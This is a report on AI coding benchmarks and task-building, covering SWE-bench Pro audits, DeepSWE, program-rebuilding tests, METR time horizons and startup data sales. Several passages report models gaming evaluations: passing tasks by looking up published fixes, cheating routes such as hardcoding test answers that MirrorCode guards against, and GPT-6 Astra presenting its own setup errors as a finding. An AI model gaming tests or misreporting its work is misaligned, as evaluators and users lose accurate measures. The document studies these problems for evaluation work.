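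Without these details, when models were given only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to tests rejecting valid solutions that took a different approach. That is probably part of the reason, but the requirements also include design decisions the model would otherwise have to make, such as what happens when there are two matches. SWE-bench Pro therefore mostly measures how well a model carries out a detailed specification in a large project.

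### The rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, partly because of looser limits on each attempt. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in a run that stopped each attempt after 50 steps or $2 of spending. In a later run without the spending limit, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, and GPT-5's score at its high reasoning setting rose from 25.9% to 41.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score in that run, 43.6%. Measured from that score, the increase to 80.3% is about 37 points instead of 57.

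The 80.3% is Anthropic's figure for its own model, Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists it alongside 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other evaluators got quite different results for some of these models. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, running it in OpenAI's Codex harness. The top score on Scale AI's own leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, was 61.5% in October 2026, but Fable 5 wasn't included. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in the same harness, which removes one source of such differences.

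Early scores were lower on the startups' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of the private tasks and 22.7% of the public ones, while GPT-5 solved 15.7% and 25.9%. Exposure to the public projects during training could explain the gap, or the private tasks may have been harder.

### OpenAI's second audit

The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro to 8 July 2026, less than five months after OpenAI had recommended the benchmark. OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the prompts, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and the filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents based on Codex then investigated each flagged task inside its environment, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task.

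The agent review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the real share could be higher.

As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests were too strict, and some checked for requirements missing from the prompt. Other prompts were misleading. In an Open Library task, the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass.

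OpenAI again had a reason to welcome a negative result. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by more than 20 points on SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the day after the audit. But others had already found problems with the benchmark, including Artificial Analysis, which dropped it from its coding index in mid-June.

### How a model passes a broken task

If about 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%. Claude Fable 5's 80.3% amounts to about 587 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed some of the broken ones:

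| | Agent review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score without passing any of them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks that Fable 5 must have passed | At least 56 | At least 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault was that the tests checked too little | About 30 | About 69 |

Some of these passes occur because the tests check too little. Suppose the Open Library tests never included a book with two matches on Google. A program that ignored the rule about multiple matches would pass without completing the task.

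But too few tasks have this main fault to account for all the passes. Even if Fable 5 passed all of those tasks, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. Some of these other tasks may have had weak tests as a secondary fault. In others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the real fix or looked it up.

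In the original setup, models could easily look up the fix because the containers included the project's history. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) reports an audit by Naman Jain, the Cursor engineer behind LiveCodeBench. Jain read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 tasks and found that 63% of its successes came from retrieving the published fix. When Cursor deleted the history and cut off internet access, the score fell by 14 points.

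The 14-point drop suggests that the model could solve many of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. If the starting score was near the 69.2% that Anthropic reported, about 44 points came from lookups, and the model kept roughly two thirds of those when it had to solve the tasks itself. This is evidence against the conclusion of Hyrax, a software vendor, that the benchmark had been measuring lookup speed and not reasoning.

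These faults both raise and lower scores, so subtracting 30% from a score wouldn't correct it. Two open models score above 95% on the repaired version by Dan, Da and colleagues, so for the newest models the faults probably caused more false failures than false passes. Scores this high also leave very little room to measure better models.

Scale AI doesn't seem to have answered the audit directly. Its October leaderboard page still described SWE-bench Pro as resistant to contamination and didn't mention OpenAI's findings. Earlier, in February, Scale AI had announced on the benchmark's code page the removal of tests included by mistake and outdated ones, such as those that passed only in 2025.

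Other developers kept using SWE-bench Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on an AI model for science, includes scores on it, but the team first changed the containers so that agents couldn't find the answers in the project's history.

### Datacurve's audit and DeepSWE

Datacurve had published criticism of SWE-bench Pro in May, before OpenAI's second audit. The company had a lot to gain from finding faults, because it sells coding data to AI labs, competes with Scale AI and was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE.

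VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes the method. Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model setups attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem, and Datacurve compared its verdicts with the tests':

| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |
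| Correct solutions rejected | 24% | 1.1% |

Datacurve reports 8% and 25% for SWE-bench Pro on its own website. The exact figures don't mean much, because only 30 graders checked the 900 attempts on each benchmark, and one faulty grader could produce 30 wrong verdicts. The judge could also be wrong. Datacurve could fix problems in its own benchmark before measuring it, which makes the comparison less fair.

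Still, Datacurve and OpenAI used different methods and both found that SWE-bench Pro often rejected correct work, which makes the general finding credible despite Datacurve's commercial interest. Datacurve's description of its competitor's tasks is less reliable. It says they involve single-file changes averaging 120 lines, but Deng and colleagues report an average of four files.

Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve's programmers wrote each task from scratch instead of adapting old pull requests, and they never submitted the solutions to the projects, so an agent can't find them in a project's history. They wrote each grader by hand to check what the program does, whatever names or structure the model chooses. The reference solutions average 668 lines. AI Engineer (2026), a summary of a conference talk by Datacurve's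 James Shi, adds that the typical project supplies only one task, which limits the advantage of knowing a few projects well.

This approach avoids several faults of mined tasks, whose issue, fix and tests were never meant to form a self-contained exam. A person who writes all three for that purpose can make sure they agree. But this takes much more labour, and DeepSWE has less than a sixth as many tasks as SWE-bench Pro's public set.

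Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, and the order of the models changed. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. Fable 5 led with 77. A lab's rank could therefore depend on which repository test an evaluator chose.

### Tests for current models and the turn to private tasks

By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped every version of SWE-bench from its main results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its rivals on these coding tests, among others:

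| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 43.6% |
| OpenAI's internal database migrations | 63.9% | 57.8% | not given | not given |

Datacurve had promised that DeepSWE would separate the leading models more clearly. Four months later, these four models scored within 7 points of one another on DeepSWE, although Gemini 3.8 Flash was far behind the other three on Terminal-Bench.

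FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests whether code meets the standards of a real project. For this test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions, including to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and aim for code that maintainers could merge. OpenAI says it didn't optimise these instructions for the benchmark. Scores from different versions of FrontierCode aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 29.3% when Anthropic released the model and 53.5% on the main part of version 1.1.

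The reported tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, include FrontierCode 2.0. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Rojas (2026) notes that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matches Astra on it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also advertises a cleaner code style, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. In *GPT-6.2 Astra & Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5*, Aleinikov (2026), an independent engineer, uses FrontierCode 2.0 and results from Artificial Analysis to compare the new OpenAI models with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

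After its first audit, OpenAI said it would invest in original tests that experts write privately. It cited GDPval, in which experts write professional tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. After its second audit, it asked for new benchmarks that experienced programmers build specifically to test models. Both statements are about testing models, but the same reasoning applies to buying training data. People reviewed every SWE-bench Pro task, and about 30% still turned out to be broken. Training sets that rely on pull-request tests with less human review probably have many of the same faults, which gives labs a reason to pay for newly written tasks or better graders.

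Checking old tasks is also getting cheaper. In OpenAI's second audit, agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and examined failed attempts. Until recently, this was too expensive to do for a whole benchmark. A lab can use similar agents to repair its existing repository tasks, as Microsoft AI did with vague prompts.

Private tasks are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because Scale AI had published 731 of its tasks, with their tests and reference solutions. Readers of the GPT-6 Astra results can't audit the internal database migration tasks. OpenAI wrote that test and ran all the models on it, and its own model scored highest.

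## Whole programs, several repositories and long projects, 2025 to 2026

Fixing bugs is only part of a programmer's work, and by 2026 researchers were also testing models on projects that would take a person weeks. A task can outgrow a bug fix in four ways:

- The model makes a larger change to one codebase, such as a feature that affects dozens of files.
- It builds a whole program, starting from an empty folder.
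- It changes several repositories that depend on one another, and the changes have to fit together.
- It works on a project in stages, and the requirements change along the way.

Tasks that involve larger changes to one codebase need the least new infrastructure. SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE already include them, and the grader still runs tests on one project. Tasks that involve whole programs, linked repositories or projects completed in stages need different environments, different graders or both.

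### Mechanize's proposal for replication training

In June 2025, Mechanize proposed a way to produce long tasks in bulk, which it called replication training (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*). The model gets a detailed specification and has to write software that behaves exactly like an existing program. The grader runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. If the original is an encryption tool, for example, the copy has to produce the same encrypted file from the same input and key.

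The title refers to the OpenAI model that showed how broad training on text could replace separate training for each narrow task. Barnett and colleagues expected the same of reinforcement learning once labs had enough varied environments. They estimated how much human work those environments would have to represent:

1. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years, working day and night.
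2. Matching the computation that leading labs spend on pre-training would take about a thousand times as much reinforcement learning, which scales six years up to 6,000.
3. They rounded this to roughly 10,000 years, because nobody knows how often future training runs will repeat each task.

Ten thousand years of round-the-clock work is about 88 million hours, enough to write 219,000 programs that each take one person ten 40-hour weeks. At $150 an hour, the expert rate that Mercor's chief executive used as an example, writing them would cost about $13 billion. Replication training avoids most of that cost because the programs already exist.

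Having a model copy existing software can test whether it follows long instructions exactly, notices its own mistakes and keeps working until everything is right. Barnett and colleagues admit that good tests still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely copy software exactly, except when they move it to a new system or replace an old version.

The method also leaves out much of what makes software good. A month earlier, *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) had listed things that are hard to grade automatically, including how well a model handles requests from customers who don't know exactly what they want, whether its code is easy to maintain, and whether it avoids early decisions that are hard to undo. A test that compares outputs measures none of these. The writers themselves doubted that replication training would be enough to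 automate all work.

### Rebuilding programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode

Two benchmarks from 2026 test models in much the same way. In one, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), models must write their own version of a program that they can run but not read, using its documentation. They can organise their code in any way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg. To make the tests, agents ran each program on many different inputs and recorded what it did.

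No model fully rebuilt any of the programs in the first round of tests. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50.9% of each program's tests on average.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, developed with METR, of 25 programs for jobs such as compressing files and analysing genetic data. When the benchmark launched in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. The two benchmarks both count a program as solved only if it passes every test, so 56% on one and zero on the other is a large difference for the same model.

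Part of the reason is probably that MirrorCode gives the model more help. The model sees example tests and has a tool for running its code against them, while ProgramBench supplies only the program and its documentation. MirrorCode also allows much longer attempts, one of which ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. ProgramBench also includes some very large programs, and the documentation for a program like FFmpeg covers only a small part of what it does.

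To prevent cheating, MirrorCode hides about 34% of its tests, because a model could pass the visible ones by storing their answers in a table. A model could also write a thin wrapper that passes every request to the original program, so its code is graded in a separate sandbox without that program. The model has no internet access. When Epoch AI told an agent to cheat, the agent never succeeded against the current setup.

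The best-known result involves gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks, but nobody timed a person doing it. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual use of a command for editing dates. Epoch AI treats this as near-perfect, although it doesn't count as solved under the benchmark's rule.

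Models had probably seen the original code during pre-training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. According to Import AI (2026), leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

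The current MirrorCode leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses different limits, so its scores aren't comparable with the 56%. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since the launch.

Neither benchmark grades the code itself. Yang, Lieret and colleagues found that models tended to put a whole program in one file, which human programmers rarely do with large projects. Such a program can get full marks even though a team would find it hard to maintain.

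### Training on whole programs

ProgramGym is a set of training environments for the same kind of task, released in October 2026. Yang, Bao and colleagues, most of them at Xiamen University, built it almost entirely with agents:

1. They collected 30,459 projects from GitHub, leaving out those that coding benchmarks already used.
2. For each project, an agent wrote scripts to install the necessary software and compile the program. When a script failed, the agent got the error message and tried again.
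3. Other agents each took one part of the program and wrote tests for it, concentrating on code that earlier tests hadn't reached.
4. Automatic checks flagged a test if the original program failed it, if repeated runs gave different results, if a dummy program passed it, or if it checked too little. The agents repaired what they could, and only tests that passed every check went into the final set.

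This produced 1,648 environments with about 404 tests each. The tests exercised 73% of a program's code on average. Agents did all the work of turning whole programs into tasks, using 137 billion model tokens, or about 83 million per environment. That is nearly 140 times the most that Microsoft AI used for one environment based on a pull request.

Yang, Bao and colleagues had a DeepSeek model attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on its better trajectories. They also wrote a harness called Program-Agent, which splits the work into studying the original, writing code and reviewing it, with a fresh conversation for each step. These are the average shares of ProgramBench tests that Qwen passed:

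| Harness | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 34.9% | 42.8% |
| Program-Agent | 55.7% | 56.3% |

Fine-tuning added 8 points in Claude Code and less than 1 in Program-Agent. The model may have learned from the DeepSeek trajectories to work more systematically, which Program-Agent already makes it do. If so, a lab with a good harness would gain little from this training data. The DeepSeek model gained only 1.3 points from Program-Agent.

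Fine-tuning also had a drawback that doesn't show in the average. In Claude Code, the number of programs for which Qwen passed at least 95% of the tests fell from seven to three, and the number it rebuilt completely fell from one to zero. These numbers are small enough that the drop could be chance. But the DeepSeek model didn't fully rebuild any ProgramBench program, so its trajectories probably contained few finished programs for Qwen to imitate.

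ProgramGym has less than 1% as many programs as the 219,000 in the rough calculation above. It also tests supervised fine-tuning, whereas Mechanize proposed reinforcement learning, so it doesn't settle whether replication training would work at the scale Mechanize had in mind. Training on the agent-built tasks in CodeMidas made a model better at building whole programs, which is more encouraging evidence.

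### A library change that two services must follow

Many companies divide their software among repositories. Suppose a shop has three: a pricing library, a checkout service that charges customers' cards, and an invoice service that prints bills. Both services use the library's `total` function, which returns an amount in dollars. A programmer changes it to return cents, because computers make small rounding errors with decimal fractions. For an order of $12.50, the two versions behave like this:

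```python
total(order)   # version 1 returns 12.50
total(order)   # version 2 returns 1250
```

The card company expects cents, so the checkout service multiplies the total by 100:

```python
def amount_to_charge(order):
    return pricing.total(order) * 100
```

If the checkout service installs version 2 without changing this line, it charges the customer $1,250. Its own tests may not notice:

```python
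def test_charge():
    pricing.total = lambda order: 12.50
    assert amount_to_charge(order) == 1250
```

The test replaces the library with a stand-in that always returns 12.50, a common way to keep tests quick and independent. The test therefore passes whichever version of the library the service actually uses. If the agent makes the correct change and stops multiplying by 100, the test fails until the agent also updates the stand-in.

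The library's tests can't catch the problem either, since the library does exactly what its programmers now want. The failure appears only when the repositories run together, so the environment needs:

- all three repositories, at versions that worked with one another
- a private package server, where the agent can publish the new library and the services can install it
- a way to start both services, with whatever database or message system connects them
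- a fake card company that records what the checkout service charges

The grader can then place an order for $12.50 and check that the card company receives a request for 1,250 cents and that the invoice shows $12.50.

It would also be useful to check that old and new versions of the services work together, because companies rarely update two services at the same instant. Suppose the checkout service also sends its total to the invoice service. Each service can be old or new, which gives four combinations, and a grader that looks only at the finished work tests one of them. If only one service has switched to cents, the invoice amount will be off by a factor of 100. A careful programmer would add a new function, `total_cents`, and keep the old function and message format until both services had switched, so that all four combinations would work.

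Tasks are usually mined from pull requests, which doesn't produce examples that span several repositories because each pull request belongs to one. SWE-bench and Multi-SWE-bench draw on many repositories, but each of their tasks changes only one. The nearest public test may be Real-SWE, which the startup Specific Labs released in September 2026. *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) describes ten tasks from the private code of real companies, such as correcting billing or moving customers to a new system. The changes often affect several services, but those services may share a repository.

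Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, or 31 of 80 attempts. That is about half what leading models scored on DeepSWE, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there are only ten tasks, and a single task that the model always solves adds ten points.

### Projects whose requirements change

Suppose the shop starts selling in Japan after the agent has finished. Japanese prices have no equivalent of cents, so the shop has to send a price of 1,250 yen to the card company as 1250. The agent now has to revisit all three repositories if it made the library return a plain number of cents, but the change is much smaller if the library returns an amount together with a currency. Both designs would have passed every test at the end of the first stage.

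To measure this difference, the harness would have to withhold the request about yen until the agent had submitted its first version, then make the agent continue from its own code. The grader could run new tests after each stage and record how much work that stage took. In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, the original program never changes, so the model doesn't have to adapt its early decisions to new requirements. The simulated workplaces that suppliers describe come closer to this kind of test.

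Passing every stage is also much harder than passing one. A model that passes each stage 90% of the time would pass five in a row 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and the real figure could be lower because early mistakes tend to cause trouble later. Scoring each stage separately would help reinforcement learning, because a single score at the end doesn't show where the attempt went wrong.

### How METR measures the length of a task

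METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to do it. Lines of code are a poor measure, since a difficult fix may need only one line. METR pays software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do its tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer took 2 hours and another took 8, the task counts as 4 hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

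A model usually makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of human length $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, a model would pass 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

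The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not the time the model takes, which is often several times shorter than a person's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that the humans used for comparison don't know the project in advance. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who works on the code every day might need much less.

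The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether it is useful for training. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When the grader scores tasks as pass or fail, only those with mixed results give a training signal, so most of these tasks would have been useless to a lab that bought them for GPT-5 by length alone.

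*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives METR's time horizon estimates as about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 2 hours for o3 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month doubling time covers models released from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, presumably because recent models have improved faster.

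### Why long horizons are uncertain

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model passes almost every task, the estimate falls beyond the longest tasks in the set, and small changes in the data can move it a long way.

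The choice of tasks also affects time horizon estimates for slightly weaker models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing public tasks, about 15% of the set, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimate by 40%, which would reduce a 12-hour horizon to about 7 hours. The model's high scores on some of the public tasks seemed legitimate, so removing them doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate.

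The human times are also uncertain. METR thinks correcting errors in them might lower leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) describes an error in the other direction. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

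The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old margins of error (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

A steady doubling time needn't mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

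*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, measures abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

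Extrapolating the old trend to everyday work is even riskier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with those OpenAI and Google had reported from their own work. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the projections from other benchmark scores, so the gap is partly an extrapolation error. But METR also says its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs, and that models do worse on messy tasks.

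### Partial credit, rubrics and reviewers

Pass-or-fail grading hides partial progress on long tasks. Under it, a version of gotree that passes 2,000 of 2,001 tests scores zero, the same as an empty file. ProgramBench therefore reports the average share of tests passed, the share of programs that pass at least 95% of their tests, and the share that pass all of them.

A rubric extends partial credit to things that tests can't check. It is a list of requirements that a person or a model marks one by one. For the change to the shop's library, it might look like this:

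- The checkout service charges the right amount.
- The company can update the two services in either order.
- The conversion between dollars and cents happens in only one place.
- The instructions for other programmers are clear.

A solution that meets the last three items but charges 100 times too much would score 75% even though it is worthless. Graders can make the first item compulsory or give it more weight, but somebody has to decide which items matter that much.

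People are usually the most trusted graders, but they are slow. If a lab made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, reviewing every attempt once for 15 minutes would take 4,000 hours. Human review is therefore more practical for final tests than for reinforcement learning, although a lab can use a smaller number of human reviews to train or check a model that grades the attempts.

The Remote Labor Index uses full human review. People compare an AI's work on freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered, and judge whether it is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The projects include web apps and data analysis, but also architecture, animation and audio, so the result is only limited evidence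 about programming ability.

Model judges are fast enough for training, but in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A judge may also favor the same kinds of output as the model being trained, and reinforcement learning will then strengthen that preference whether or not it improves the work. The risk is smallest when tests check everything they can and the judge scores only the rest.

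### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI's staff have been testing whether models could do their jobs. In October 2026, they gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A rubric listed what Epoch AI expects of an employee on each task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model.

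Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because the staff would have rejected or revised all of the work. The missing 35% also tends to be the harder part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Most of the experiment may have been sound, but that mistake made the conclusion wrong.

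The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

Epoch AI reported another round in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

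A model can lead the index and still do poorly at particular jobs, because a combined score can hide large differences between fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall but trailed it by 3 in software engineering. Many benchmarks also rely on answers that are easy to grade, whereas Epoch AI's staff judge qualities such as how clear a chart is.

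Both models also scored low on another demanding test, GDPx, which SemiAnalysis built from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they call Astra bad at software engineering. Safety filters lowered both scores by stopping the models from attempting some tasks. Epoch AI's trial is small and reflects one organisation's standards, but it shows that a model can lead the benchmarks and still need a person to correct its work.

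## Private code and work records, 2025 to 2026

Most professional programmers work on private code, and their employers also keep the tickets, emails and chat messages that explain why it changed. By the end of 2025, AI companies were buying both the code and these records. That December, the supplier Turing announced Project Lazarus, a programme to acquire complete private repositories, design documents and testing logs from defunct startups, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026).

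### What private code adds

Tasks mined from GitHub have public answers, so a model may have memorised the fix or may look it up during the attempt, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for most of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed. A model can't do either with unpublished code, as long as the lab deletes the later history from the container and hasn't already pre-trained on the repository. A lab that buys a repository therefore has to decide which parts to train on as text and which to save for tasks.

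Many public projects are libraries and tools for other programmers, while a company's private code might schedule staff or charge customers, and it often depends on several other systems. This may partly explain why early models scored lower on the startups' code in SWE-bench Pro than on its public projects.

A company's records of work on its code may be worth as much as the code. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from a Chinese business newspaper, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. An IT ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and GitHub stores the code change. Public projects have issues and review comments too, but few have a record that runs from a non-programmer's complaint to the final fix, including the explanations engineers tried and gave up on.

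### From a login problem to a task

Suppose the website belongs to an airline, and its records contain:

1. a ticket from a pilot who hasn't been able to log in since Monday's update
2. a chat in which two engineers rule out the password system, then notice that the problem affects only people whose staff numbers start with zero
3. a pull request that a reviewer rejected
4. a second pull request, with tests, that the company merged

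The fault is in this function:

```python
def find_employee(number):
    return employees.get(str(int(number)))
```

Converting the staff number to an integer removes any stray spaces, but it also removes the leading zeros. The rejected pull request put them back by padding every number to six digits. That would have locked out the airline's contractors, who have five-digit numbers. The merged one treats the number as text and removes only the spaces:

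```python
def find_employee(number):
    return employees.get(number.strip())
```

To make a task from this, an engineer or an agent restores the repository to its state before the first pull request, deletes the later history, and installs the project in a container with an invented staff list. The ticket becomes the prompt. The grader tries both kinds of number:

```python
assert find_employee("004821") == "Ana"   # fail-to-pass
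assert find_employee("51877") == "Ben"    # pass-to-pass
```

The original code fails the first test, the rejected change fails the second, and the merged change passes both. The rejected change is useful because it is a real programmer's mistake. If the grader accepted it, the task would need better tests. DeepSeek similarly used people's wrong contest submissions when it chose tests for R1.

The chat reveals most of the answer, so it doesn't belong in the prompt. But a supplier could use it to script a simulated colleague who mentions the zeros only if the model asks which employees had the problem. This would test whether the model asks sensible questions, which SWE-bench tasks don't do.

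Recreating the environment the code runs in is likely to be the hard part. An airline's login code, for example, would probably depend on a staff database, a password service and perhaps another company's software. The buyer of an archive from a company that has shut down gets the code but not the running systems, so someone has to build stand-ins.

### Sales by closing startups

SimpleClosure, a company that handles the paperwork when startups shut down, arranged many of the known sales. Its customer cielo24, a transcription company, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and tickets for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to a Forbes story quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* (2026). SimpleClosure was then launching Asset Hub, a marketplace for this kind of material.

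Most sales were smaller. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* cites Forbes's figures of nearly 100 deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* puts the total at over $1 million. If the total was close to $1 million, the average deal was near the bottom of Forbes's range and cielo24 accounted for a large share of the money.

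MIT Technology Review covered the subject again in October, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) summarises its findings. Asset Hub had by then handled more than 150 deals, and 47% of SimpleClosure's deals included code or data. The company expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of the year. Even 200 deals would have to average $50,000 each to reach that total, so the forecast depends on much higher prices or many more sales.

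Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup in 2026, got about $25,000 for its code through SimpleClosure. He was still due another payment, probably about $15,000, for the startup's files and messages.

Surge AI, one of the buyers, uses company archives to build environments where agents practise tasks. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, told MIT Technology Review that one company's Slack messages alone can be worth more than another company's much fuller archive, if the conversations are varied and detailed enough.

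### Spirit Airlines' archive

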